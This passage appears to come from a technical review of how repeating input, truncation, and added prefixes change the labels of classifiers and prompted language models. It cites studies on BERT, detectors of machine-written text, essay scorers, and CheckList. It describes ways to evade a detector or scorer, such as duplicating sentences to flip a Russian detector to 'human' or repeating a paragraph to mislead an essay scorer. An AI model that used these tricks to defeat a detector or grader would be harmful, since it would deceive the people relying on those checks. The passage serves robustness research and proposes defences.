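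In the Amazon study of GPT-2 classifiers, numbering tokens from the first real word stopped padding from flipping labels. That wouldn't help here either, because the second copy would still occupy new positions. Kasa and colleagues also found that the same shift in scores changed more labels with five classes, because the margins were narrower. If that holds for repeated input, SST-5 should show more flips than SST-2.

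An encoder adds special start and end markers around the text, and repeating the text doesn't duplicate them. Suppose that in one attention head the text gets 40% of the attention and the markers get 60%. If the raw scores stay the same, doubling the text raises its share to 80/140, or about 57%. In general, a share of p becomes 2p/(1 + p). The increase is largest when p is about 41%, at about 17 percentage points, so this example is close to the maximum for doubling. When the head is computing a marker's vector, this shift directly affects the vector used to predict the label, because the standard method reads the label from a marker's final vector.

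When the input is repeated, the beginning of the second copy follows the end of the first, and attention can link them. If the experimenter leaves out the space between copies, the words where they meet run together, and the result (e.g. "funpredictable") may also split into tokens that don't appear in the original.

**Truncation.** BERT can't process more than 512 tokens, as *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) notes. With one marker at each end, that leaves 510 for the text. If the software cuts off the end of anything longer, there are three cases:

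| Length of the original | What the classifier receives after repetition |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 255 tokens | Two complete copies |
| 256 to 509 tokens | One complete copy and the beginning of another |
| 510 tokens or more | Exactly what it received before |

So the flip rate for the longest texts is zero for an uninteresting reason. In mid-length texts, the opening counts for more than the rest. For example, the input would contain the first half of a 340-token review twice and the second half once, which could matter if the review begins with praise and ends with complaints.

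Cutting the end off a doubled text removes nothing that the classifier would have read in the original. The exception is a task with two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where doubling the first text can push the second past the length limit. Truncation can also be very harmful when it removes words that appear nowhere else in the input. *DocBERT* (2019) reports that cutting IMDB reviews to 256 tokens lowered BERT's accuracy below that of a much smaller recurrent network.

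**Unfamiliar lengths.** Texts in SST-2 average 18 words, so a classifier fine-tuned on it has seen few inputs of 36 words and hardly any of 72. Pérez and colleagues mention earlier observations that the original transformer struggles with lengths that weren't in its training data. *Intelligent Learning Rate Distribution to reduce Catastrophic Forgetting in Transformers* (2024) reports that BERT coped well with a move from longer sentences to shorter ones on SST-2 and on QNLI, a question-answering dataset. Repeating the input involves the opposite move, from shorter texts to longer ones.

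Finding out how many labels flip takes an experiment, because some of these effects may cancel out, and a fine-tuned encoder may have learned to depend very little on absolute positions or on the balance between text and markers.

### Repeated sentences in a Russian detector

The most detailed measurement on trained classifiers comes from detectors of machine-written text. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, assembled 1,882 Russian documents, 803 written by people and 1,079 by four language models. One detector was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, based on 22 measurements of style. Kirichenko trained 18 versions of it, each time holding out a different group of documents for testing, such as one genre or the output of one model.

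For the stress test, Kirichenko chose 60 documents in advance and applied ten changes to each. Not every version of the classifier was eligible to score every document, so each change was tested on 464 document-classifier pairs. One change copied every fourth sentence and put the copy next to the original. Another shortened the text by about as much as the copying lengthened it.

| | Copying every fourth sentence | Shortening |
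| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in length | +25% | −24% |
| Paragraphs lost (median) | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Labels flipped, out of 464 | 109 | 4 |
| Average share of classifiers that flipped per document | 45.1% | 1.5% |

The label flipped in 109 pairs (23.5%), always from "machine" to "human". The average flip rate per document is much higher because the flips were concentrated in documents that only a few versions scored.

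The table includes paragraph figures because both changes also removed most of the paragraph breaks. The program split each text into sentences and rejoined them with single spaces, so neither change is a clean test of length or repetition. Still, shortening removed more paragraph breaks and flipped almost no predictions, so lost breaks can't explain the difference, and neither can the size of the change in length.

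Kirichenko traced the flips mainly to one feature, which measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies over a document. Neighbouring sentences typically have a similarity of about 0.5, but a sentence and its copy have a similarity of 1, so the copies raised the variation in all 60 documents, by a median of 7.9 standard deviations. In the training data, human texts varied more than machine texts (a median of 0.091 against 0.075), so higher variation made all 18 versions more likely to label a text as human.

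Kirichenko attributes that association to the way the corpus was collected. Word-for-word repeats occurred only in the human documents, often because a program had extracted the same passage from a web page twice. Even after cleaning, more than a tenth of the sentences were repeats in 17 human documents and in no machine ones. This is probably only part of the explanation. Seventeen documents are about 2% of the human texts, too few to produce such a difference between medians, so the human texts in this corpus most likely vary more even without the repeats.

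Under either explanation, the direction of the flips depends on the training corpus. Kirichenko warns that the mechanism is specific to this classifier and corpus, and doesn't make repetition a general sign of human writing. If the machine texts had been more variable than the human ones, the same edit would have pushed documents towards "machine".

The study also contains an association in the opposite direction. Before the cleaning, the classifier wrongly flagged 49.5% of the human documents in which more than a tenth of the sentences were repeats, compared with 11.6% of the other human documents. The layout of the repeats may explain this. Repeating a whole block of text doesn't put identical sentences side by side, so it would hardly affect the feature behind the 109 flips, and it may have moved other features the opposite way.

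The 23.5% result is for copied sentences placed next to each other, which also limits what the experiment implies about writing a whole text twice. Every pair of neighbouring sentences would then occur twice, with one new pair at the join, so the variation would barely change and this detector might well be more stable.

### Other measurements

The closest thing to tests of repeating the whole input comes from automatic essay scoring, where the output is a grade instead of a label. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that the winning entry in an early challenge to mislead an essay scorer repeated one paragraph 37 times.

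Recent results disagree even on whether repeating a response raises or lowers its grade. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, studied scorers built on pretrained transformers. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report that adding a full copy of the response raised the grade in that study by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. They repeated the test on their own two-stage system, in which a language model looks for specified behaviours in a student's answer, such as signs of collaboration, and a regression trained on human ratings turns these findings into a grade from 1 to 5. On 545 answers, a second copy lowered the average grade from 3.11 to 2.82, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

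As a control, Walsh and Ivan also added a sentence that restated the scenario in the question. This made the answers 77% longer on average, but the mean grade was almost unchanged at 3.12, so the added length alone is unlikely to have caused the drop. They suggest that duplication made the answers less clear. The opposite result for the earlier scorer fits a long-standing complaint that essay scoring systems reward length, but the two studies used different essays, scales and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

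A lower grade may not be a mistake, either. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) includes repeated sentences among its tests and holds that a scorer should penalise them, since students repeat themselves to fill space. By that standard, repetition changes the correct grade for an essay, and the scorer whose grades went up was wrong to raise them.

Repetition has also changed the labels of some safety classifiers, as *Overflip* (2026) reports.

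Direct measurements of how repeated input affects ordinary sentiment and topic classifiers are very scarce. Test suites for these tasks tend to concentrate on changes that real writers make. For instance, *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) replaces words with synonyms, adds typos and inserts negations. Measuring how often a fine-tuned BERT changes its label when film reviews are doubled would take an afternoon, but published results are hard to find. For word-count models, the effect of repetition can be derived exactly with algebra. For encoders, we know why repetition could change the label but have little idea how often it does.

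### Remedies

The most direct fix is to remove the duplicate before classification. If a program reduces both x and xx to the same text, the classifier receives the same input and the label cannot change. A simple rule is to keep only the first occurrence of each sentence, but this fails on "predictable with no fun predictable with no fun", which looks like one sentence because it has no full stop. Checking whether the second half of the input equals the first half catches that case. Neither rule catches a second copy that contains a typo; catching that would require approximate matching.

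Some repetition is legitimate. Among the 17 documents with leftover repeats, Kirichenko judged the repeats to be extraction errors in ten and genuine in four, including papers with a doubled bibliography and an article with a repeated block of interview questions, and left three unresolved. In spam filtering, repetition is also a useful clue, so a better design than simply deleting repeats is to remove the extra copies from the text but pass their number to the classifier as a separate feature. For essays, Walsh and Ivan recommend flagging unusual answers, which lets a person decide what score a duplicated one should get.

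Cleaning the training data is worthwhile but doesn't replace cleaning the input. Kirichenko corrected 103 documents before the final runs. 34 of the human documents were then too short for the study, because they had reached its 700-word minimum only through duplicated text. The cleaning removed about four-fifths of the cases of heavy repetition, but the classifiers trained on the cleaned corpus still produced the 109 flips.

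Length normalisation makes a word-count model immune to repetition, except for effects where the copies join. But it also makes ten complaints in a 200-word review count the same as one complaint in 20 words, although the longer review offers more evidence. Counting each word once per text avoids dividing by length but discards real differences in how often a writer uses a word. In an encoder, averaging the token vectors instead of reading a single marker makes the last step insensitive to repetition, but positions and markers still affect the earlier layers. Dropping position encodings would remove more of the problem, but it would also remove information about word order, which most tasks need.

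The last option is to train on texts of varied lengths, including some doubled texts with their original labels. This targets the unfamiliar positions and the changed balance between text and markers without changing the model. Some indirect evidence suggests that training on repeated text does no harm. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) fine-tuned decoders to turn texts into vectors for use in other tasks, and the average classification score was 77.43 with every text repeated and 76.57 without. However, those models received repeated text both in training and in use, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on a mixture would give x and xx the same label.

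## Repeating the input to a prompted language model

Repeating the input can improve a prompted classifier's answers as well as disrupt them. Each token in a decoder can attend only to earlier text, so tokens in the first copy of the prompt are processed without what follows them, while tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. An encoder can gain little from repetition because its tokens can already attend to the whole text.

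### What the second copy adds

A prompt can put the review before the question: "Predictable with no fun. Is this review positive or negative?" The vectors for "positive" and "negative" can then depend on the review, but the vectors for the review's words can't depend on the question, and the vector for "no" can't depend on "fun".

If the question comes before the review, the vectors for the review's words can depend on the question, but the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are the same whatever the review says. The model can compare the labels with the review only in the last vector of the prompt, from which it predicts its answer.

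When a question-first prompt of L tokens is repeated, the token at position i of the second copy can draw on all L tokens of the first copy and the first i tokens of the second. The second "negative" can therefore draw on "no fun" from the first copy, and the second "no" can draw on "fun". The vectors in the first copy don't depend on later tokens, so they stay unchanged, and any change in the answer has to come through the second copy.

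Repeating only the review does less, and its effect depends on where the question is:

| Order of the prompt | Can the labels draw on the review? | Can "no" draw on "fun"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review, question | Yes | No |
| Question, review | No | No |
| Review, review, question | Yes | In the second copy |
| Question, review, review | No | In the second copy |
| Question, review, question, review | In the second copy | In the second copy |

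Repeating the whole prompt and repeating only the review are different tests of a classifier. Only a developer can repeat the whole prompt, because a person who submits a review controls just the review text. Results for whole prompts are therefore mostly about a prompting technique, and a test of odd user input should double only the review.

### Tests of the explanation

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested this account on multiple-choice questions about a passage. They gave 21 open decoders the passage either before or after the question and answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is close to what the models scored with no passage.

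The results gave little support to two other explanations. One was that the models forgot the options while reading the passage, but they recalled 94.7% of the options with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. The other was that the format was unfamiliar. Solved examples should then have helped a lot, but five of them raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

Models that can use later tokens had much smaller gaps between the two orders. The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, and near zero in Dream, which is similar in size to the larger decoders. BERT and two similar encoders had a gap of 0.02 points, but this is weak evidence because they seem to have scored near chance, and a model that guesses will do equally badly in either order.

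Ok and Lee also found that when the passage came last, repeating just the options after it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%, as the account predicts. With the passage first, stopping the options from drawing on it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% for the passage-last order, so the block probably lowered accuracy in other ways too.

In sentiment analysis, the review corresponds to the passage and the labels to the options, so a prompt that lists the labels before the review has the weaker layout. The gap between layouts may be smaller than in reading tests, because "positive" means much the same for every review, while the options in a reading test make sense only with the passage. Length also matters, as the gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 on the two with long ones.

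### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) report the largest gains, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They compared sending each prompt once with sending it twice in a row, using seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions, two sets of mathematics problems and two tasks they designed. They ran each multiple-choice set with the question first and again with the options first, for a total of ten set-ups and 70 pairs of model and set-up.

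When the models were told not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 pairs and never significantly lowered it. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1 on McNemar's test), but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, which fits the causal-attention account.

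In the most dramatic result, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3% on one of the custom exercises, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50. Leviathan and colleagues designed both exercises to show the method's usefulness, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary tasks. But the exercises account for only 14 of the 70 pairs, so at least 33 of the 56 pairs on standard tests showed significant gains.

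As a control, Leviathan and colleagues padded the input with full stops to the length of the doubled prompt, then added an instruction to ignore them. This did not improve accuracy, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gains.

Encouraging the models to think step by step removed most of the benefit of repetition, which then produced 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. The researchers point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy. Ok and Lee found something similar in Gemini 3 Flash, where putting the passage last lowered performance by 11.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.0 points with it.

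An accuracy gain means that some answers changed. Flash-Lite's gain of 76 points on the list of names means at least 76% of its answers changed. The ties don't show that answers stayed the same either, because McNemar's test doesn't measure how many changed. A developer who adds repetition to a working classifier should expect some decisions to change, including some that were correct.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and none of the tasks is sentiment or topic classification. Tests from 2026 use newer models, but also mostly on exam questions, and their results are more mixed. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, compared ordinary prompts with full repetition and with a method of their own that repeats only selected tokens. These are their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model:

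| Test set | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Selected tokens repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

Full repetition helped on five of the seven sets but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.2 points. On the same test, it lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised Llama 3.2's by 0.7. So the 2025 experiment's finding of no losses doesn't hold for every model and task.

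In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) asked 25 school-test questions in 43 languages, five times each. Repetition raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 78.9% to 84.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's went from 87.5% to 86.6%. They conclude that the benefit depends on the model.

A simpler explanation is that Claude did a lot of reasoning in a test that was supposed to exclude it. Claude had instructions to write out its reasoning before giving the letter, while GPT-5.1 had instructions to reply with a letter. Claude used about 525 tokens per answer and GPT-5.1 about 11. The earlier experiment would predict a result close to zero for Claude under these conditions. The 5,375 answers in each condition are also far from independent, because they cover only 25 distinct questions.

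### Repeating part of the prompt

Repeating only the question seems to do little when the question already follows the text. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets, with the question written one, three or five times in the prompt. The largest gain was 6 points, but no setting showed a significant effect.

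The null result conflicts less with Leviathan and colleagues' findings than it appears to, because in the main setting the passage came first, so the model could draw on all of it when reading even a single copy of the question. The result is evidence against the idea that repetition works simply by emphasising the question.

Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model can use the question when it processes the passage. Accuracy was about the same as with the question only at the end. Together with Ok and Lee's results, this suggests that for a classifier it matters more that the model can use the review when it processes the labels than the reverse.

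The 6-point gain was for Llama-3.1 8B answering from memory, with no passage. The question makes up nearly the whole input in that setting, so repeating it is closer to repeating the whole prompt. A net gain of 30 answers out of 500 would usually be significant under McNemar's test if it were the only comparison, but it is the largest of 120, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

Repeating the question has worked better on reasoning problems. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, presented each question twice in 112 experiments on 14 datasets. They report consistent improvements except in a few cases with the original ChatGPT. In a typical arithmetic problem, the question contains all the information, so repeating it repeats most of the prompt. Unlike Leviathan and colleagues, Xu, Tao and colleagues found that repetition also helped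 when combined with step-by-step reasoning. The two papers used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

The selected-token method in the table above uses less memory and computation than full repetition. Doubling a prompt doubles the memory the model needs for it and roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Widjaja and colleagues trained a small add-on network to find the tokens that would be hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text, then appended the top 15% to the prompt with a request to pay attention to them. This kept most of the average gain and avoided the loss on MMLU, while using 59.4% of the memory and 79.0% of the computation that full repetition needs to process the prompt.

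The closest evidence on repeating only the text to be classified comes from *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. Its method, called echo embeddings, writes a text twice but takes the vectors only from the second copy. The researchers first tested whether vectors for the beginning of a sentence in the second copy contain information about its ending. They compared these vectors across sentences that began identically but ended differently. With a single copy, the vectors would be identical because the model has not yet read the endings, but in the second copy they were usually more similar when the endings had similar meanings.

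Repeating the input raised Mistral 7B's average classification score from 58.2 to 64.1 without fine-tuning. Two sizes of LLaMA 2 gained 5 to 6 points. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* also modified Mistral so that each word could attend to later words, then fine-tuned it. This version scored 76.7, slightly below the 77.4 for a fine-tuned model with repetition, so access to later words may not be the only reason that repetition helps.

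These gains don't carry over directly to a prompted classifier that receives a doubled review. Echo embeddings average the vectors of the second copy, whereas a prompted model predicts its answer from the end of the prompt. The prompt used for echo embeddings also labels the text as repeated or rewritten. A classifier that receives "predictable with no fun predictable with no fun" without explanation might treat the duplication as part of the review.

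### When there are many copies

Additional copies eventually stop adding evidence. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, tested 13 open models (2 encoders and 11 decoders). Each prompt began with a noun written 1 to 30 times. Wang measured the probability that the model gave to the same noun either directly after the copies or at the end of a new clause such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

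Measured directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models that Wang tested this way. Measured at the end of the new clause, it usually rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average was 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty.

For each word, Wang calculated how far the probability at 30 copies was below its peak, as a percentage of the peak. The average drop ranged from 13.8% in SmolLM2-1.7B to 73.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Wang's main result is that the drop was reliably above zero in all 13 models, but the calculation almost guarantees this. The peak is the highest of a word's six values, including the value at 30 copies, so the drop can never be negative. The average curves are better evidence, and in 12 of the 13 models they peaked before 30 copies. In a follow-up in Spanish, Chinese, German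 and French, 30 of 42 average curves did the same.

To find the cause, Wang replaced the 30 copies in four models:

- **Unrelated material:** with random words, 30 copies of "table" or nothing at all, the noun's probability fell below 0.001.
- **Words of related meaning:** the probability was 0.012 to 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 for the 30 copies.
- **Three copies of the noun:** the probability clearly rose in two models and fell in one, OLMo-2-7B, whose peak was at ten copies. The result for the fourth was unclear.

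Wang concludes that exact repetition, not length, causes the effect. The first two replacements don't establish this because they remove the noun entirely, and a model rarely predicts a word it hasn't been given anyway. A prompt with three copies of the noun and 27 other words would better separate length from repetition.

Lack of attention to the copies doesn't seem to explain the fall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention on the whole block of copies grew from about 11% at three copies to 47% at thirty, although each copy got less. The two other decoders Wang examined showed the same pattern, but in the encoder the total changed little. These correlations don't identify the mechanism.

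Wang did not test exactly two copies. The average probability peaked at three or more copies in 11 of the 13 models, so it is probably still rising at two copies in most of them. Repeating a single word is also very different from repeating a whole prompt.

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) shows that repeating an assertion in a prompt can change a model's answer. The paper also shows that the model's internal state converges as the number of repetitions grows, so further copies eventually make almost no difference.

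Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for decoders in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. The final vectors for a sequence of n tokens and for the same sequence with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as n grows, provided that the influence of position fades to zero with distance. They call this representational collapse.

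For example, suppose a token gives equal attention to n copies of the digit 1, each with a value of 1, and to one other token with a value of 0. The average is n/(n + 1). Going from 5 copies to 6 raises it from 0.833 to 0.857, but going from 50 to 51 raises it only from 0.9804 to 0.9808. Neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.004 apart in the 16-bit format bf16, so the averages for 50 and 51 copies both round to 0.9805 and the model can't distinguish them at that precision.

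In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference approached the limits of the number format at around 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. A doubled film review consists of varied words, so there is little reason to expect collapse to flip its label.

The danger is greater for texts with long runs of the same token, such as hundreds of identical emoji followed by one word that determines the label. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a long string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, because information from an early token has more routes through the layers to the final vector. In Gemma, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. Shortening long runs before the text reaches a classifier should have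 a similar effect.

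## Adding a fixed phrase in front of the input

Putting the same phrase in front of every text can affect a classifier in three ways. The phrase adds words that may count as evidence for a label, moves the original words to later positions, and can frame those words, as "My friend said that" does. The effect of the added words is the easiest to work out, because a classifier that only counts words ignores position and framing.

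### Why added words shift every score equally

Take a linear classifier with two labels, and write s(x) for the lead of "positive" over "negative" on text x. Every word adds its own fixed amount to this lead, so a prefix p adds the same total, c, whatever text follows it:

s(px) = s(x) + c.

A phrase can have a large c without expressing any opinion. In Jurafsky and Martin's five training reviews, "film" occurs once, in a positive review ("the most fun film of the summer"). The other words of "Here is a film review:" don't occur, so the classifier ignores them. The prefix therefore adds log(2/29) − log(1/34) = 0.85 to the lead of "positive" over "negative". This changes the label of "predictable with no fun" from negative, by 0.62, to positive, by 0.23.

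The same 0.85 goes to every other text. Here are five scores, with that review in the second row:

| Lead of "positive" before | Lead with the prefix | Label before | Label with the prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.10 | −1.25 | negative | negative |
| −0.62 | +0.23 | negative | positive |
| −0.30 | +0.55 | negative | positive |
| +0.40 | +1.25 | positive | positive |
| +1.50 | +2.35 | positive | positive |

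Both flips go from "negative" to "positive", and no text could flip the other way because c is positive. The flip rate is the share of texts whose original lead lies between −0.85 and 0. The ranking of the five texts doesn't change, so any measure that depends only on ranking stays the same. Moving the threshold for "positive" from 0 to 0.85 restores all the original labels. The prefix can raise accuracy if the classifier was labelling too many texts "negative" without it.

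With more than two labels, the prefix adds a separate constant to each label's score. It can therefore change a text's predicted label only to one with a larger constant, and subtracting the constants restores the original predictions.

Binary naive Bayes is an exception because it counts each word only once per input. If the prefix is "Here is a film review:", the word "film" doesn't change the score of a review that already contains it, but it moves the score of any other review towards "positive", so the prefix can change the ranking.

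### Averages and nonlinear classifiers

Some classifiers average their word vectors before the final linear step. If the prefix has m words and the text has N, the new score is a weighted average of the scores that the classifier would give to each of them alone:

s(px) = N/(N + m) · s(x) + m/(N + m) · s(p).

A five-word prefix makes up 56% of this average for a four-word review, 22% for an average SST-2 review and 2% for an average IMDB review. All flips are still towards the label that the classifier would give the prefix alone, but a single threshold may no longer correct them. Suppose the prefix alone scores −0.4, a four-word review scores +0.3 and a 233-word review scores +0.2. Adding the prefix lowers the short review's score to −0.09 and the long one's only to +0.19, which reverses their order.

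In a neural network, the shift can also depend on the rest of the text. A typical hidden unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Adding a fixed amount to that input changes the unit's output if the input was already near or above the threshold, but has no effect if it was far below. In a transformer, how much attention the prefix gets also depends on the words that follow it.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence that real classifiers don't apply a constant shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the CheckList test suite, they added clearly negative phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and checked whether the predicted sentiment became more positive. A linear classifier with sensible weights would never raise its score in this test. Google's commercial classifier raised its score by more than 0.1 on 34.6% of the tweets, and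 RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, did so on 13.2%. Averaging could explain some of this, because adding a mild insult to a furious tweet makes its average sentiment less negative.

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, tested the constant-shift model on three language models that judged logic puzzles. The prefixes were vectors optimised to change the answers, not readable phrases. For each prefix, Chen estimated one shift from some of the puzzles and used it to predict the margins on the others. For Gemma 4 31B, the predictions explained 80% to 84% of the variation in the margins. For two Qwen models, they were worse than assuming the same average margin for every puzzle. The Qwen predictions improved a lot when the shift could differ between the two correct answers. They were then right about whether the answer would flip on 51–79% of targeted puzzles, up from 10–46%, depending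 on the model and task. Ordinary phrases may behave more simply than optimised vectors, but the results show that a threshold change that works for one model can fail for another.

### Shifted positions

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) used a method they call phase shifting to separate the effect of shifted positions from that of the added words. They changed only the position numbers, so that a sentence of n tokens got positions k + 1 to k + n instead of 1 to n. The distances between its words stayed the same.

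The researchers tested 11 models from four families: RoBERTa, BART (which has both an encoder and a decoder), GPT-2 and OPT (decoders with up to 30 billion parameters). All of them learn a separate vector for each absolute position. To avoid exaggerating the harm, the researchers kept the special start marker in first place, because moving it along with the sentence made every model worse. They also put an end-of-sentence marker before the text, as in much of the models' training data, which helped further.

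Even so, most of the models did badly. One test used pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, and a model passed if it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Scores fell sharply with the shift in starting position in every model family except RoBERTa. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they began at the usual position.

Sinha and colleagues tested prompted OPT models on six tasks, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether one follows from another. Without solved examples, accuracy on most tasks fell sharply as the text was shifted further. With five examples, the losses were smaller but still ranged from 2% to 40%. Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. The effect was also erratic, and accuracy was sometimes highest at a shifted position. For instance, OPT-30B without examples did best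 on the paraphrase task when the text was shifted by 300 places.

Classifiers from all four families were fine-tuned on three tasks with shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300, and each was tested at every shift. Performance fell whenever the test shift differed from the training shift. It was also lower when both shifts were the same nonzero value, which suggests that the later positions were less well trained during pretraining.

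These shifts are far larger than the one from a short lead-in such as "Review:", so the experiments are more relevant to long boilerplate, such as a legal notice at the top of every email. The left padding that changed labels in Kasa and colleagues' GPT-2 classifiers is a naturally occurring example of the same kind of shift.

Relative position encodings remove most of this problem, because a prefix doesn't change the distances between the words that follow it. Rotary encodings, a common relative type, rotate each token's query q and key k by an angle proportional to the token's position. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, the attention score between tokens i and j is

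(Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢk).

With relative encodings, the attention score depends on the tokens' positions only through the difference j − i, so moving both tokens by five places doesn't change the score. Sinha and colleagues note that phase shifting therefore can't be used to test these encodings. Among the well-known models they list, BERT, GPT-3 and OPT learn absolute positions, while GPT-J (2021), GPT-NeoX and PaLM (both 2022) use rotary encodings. Most open decoders since then, including newer versions of Llama and Qwen, also use rotary encodings.

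A prefix can still increase the distance between the text and any start marker or instruction that comes before the prefix. This matters for an encoder that predicts the label from the start marker. The words of the prefix also receive some of the attention, whatever the position encoding.

A model with absolute positions can learn to ignore shifts in position if it is trained on them. *SHAPE* (Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) draws a random number between 0 and 500 for each training text and adds it to all the positions. The model can't rely on absolute positions, so it has to learn from the distances between words. The shift is zero when the trained model is used.

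Kiyono and colleagues tested this on English–German translation. They trained models on blocks of ten sentences, then moved the first sentence of each block to the end and checked how well the models translated it. On a standard 100-point scale of translation quality, the score fell from 28.8 to 20.7 with ordinary training and from 28.5 to 27.1 with random shifts. The encoder's vectors for a text were almost identical at shifts of 0, 100, 250 and 500. On ordinary test sentences, random shifts reduced neither translation quality (30.49 against 30.46) nor speed.

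The experiment used models trained from scratch and did not include classifiers. The method should be easy to use when fine-tuning BERT on short texts, although BERT's 512-token limit leaves little room to shift a 400-token review.

### Framing phrases

A prefix can also change what a text means, which makes it harder to say whether a flip is a mistake. Compare four ways to introduce the same review in sentiment analysis:

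| Kind of phrase | The review afterwards | The correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral lead-in | Review: predictable with no fun | Stays negative |
| Speaker's stance | I think that it was predictable with no fun | Stays negative |
| Attribution | My friend said that it was predictable with no fun | Depends on whose opinion counts |
| Negation | It is not true that it was predictable with no fun | No longer negative |

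The lead-in "I think that" is the safest choice for a stress test because it softens the claim slightly but doesn't reverse it. It would, however, change the correct label in a task that separates opinions from statements of fact.

When a prefix attributes the text to someone else, the correct label depends on whether the original labelling instructions ask for the author's opinion or any opinion in the text. CheckList gives priority to the author's opinion, with tests such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." Commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon got 45% to 68% of these tests wrong, BERT 39% and RoBERTa 30%. The correct label for "My friend said that it was predictable with no fun" is less clear because the author expresses no view. "Negative" is reasonable if the only other label is "positive", but "neutral" is better if the task allows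 it.

When a prefix negates the sentence that follows, a classifier that keeps the same label is usually wrong. CheckList includes sentences with the negation well before the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The three commercial classifiers failed on 98% to 100% of these, BERT on 74% and RoBERTa on 30%. If a stress test wrongly treated "It is not true that" as neutral, classifiers that ignore an early negation would get an excellent flip rate.

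An added phrase can change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. Tran's language-model judge often classified an added persona or emotional preamble as changing the message. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also added personas and emotional phrases, along with other small changes, but they checked whether the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. Of the cases they judged, 99.8% passed. Their check is the right one for a stress test that reuses the old labels.

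### How often labels change

Two of CheckList's tests add irrelevant text. For sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues added random web links and user names to airline tweets. They counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so the true flip rates are at least as high as these:

| Classifier | Failures after adding a random link or user name |
| --- | --- |
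| RoBERTa | 7.4% |
| Microsoft | 9.6% |
| BERT | 11.4% |
| Google | 13.4% |
| Amazon | 24.8% |

The other test added an irrelevant sentence to the passage in a reading-comprehension task, which changed 9.8% of BERT's answers. In both tests the added text varied from item to item and did not have to come first, so these rates are only a rough guide to the effect of a fixed prefix. The tweets also differed from the film reviews used to train BERT and RoBERTa, even before text was added.

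In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) put a space, "Hello.", "Hello!" or "Howdy!" in front of the whole prompt for language models used as classifiers. They tested ChatGPT (the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 tasks, including film-review sentiment, sarcasm and toxicity, with 11,000 predictions per model in total.

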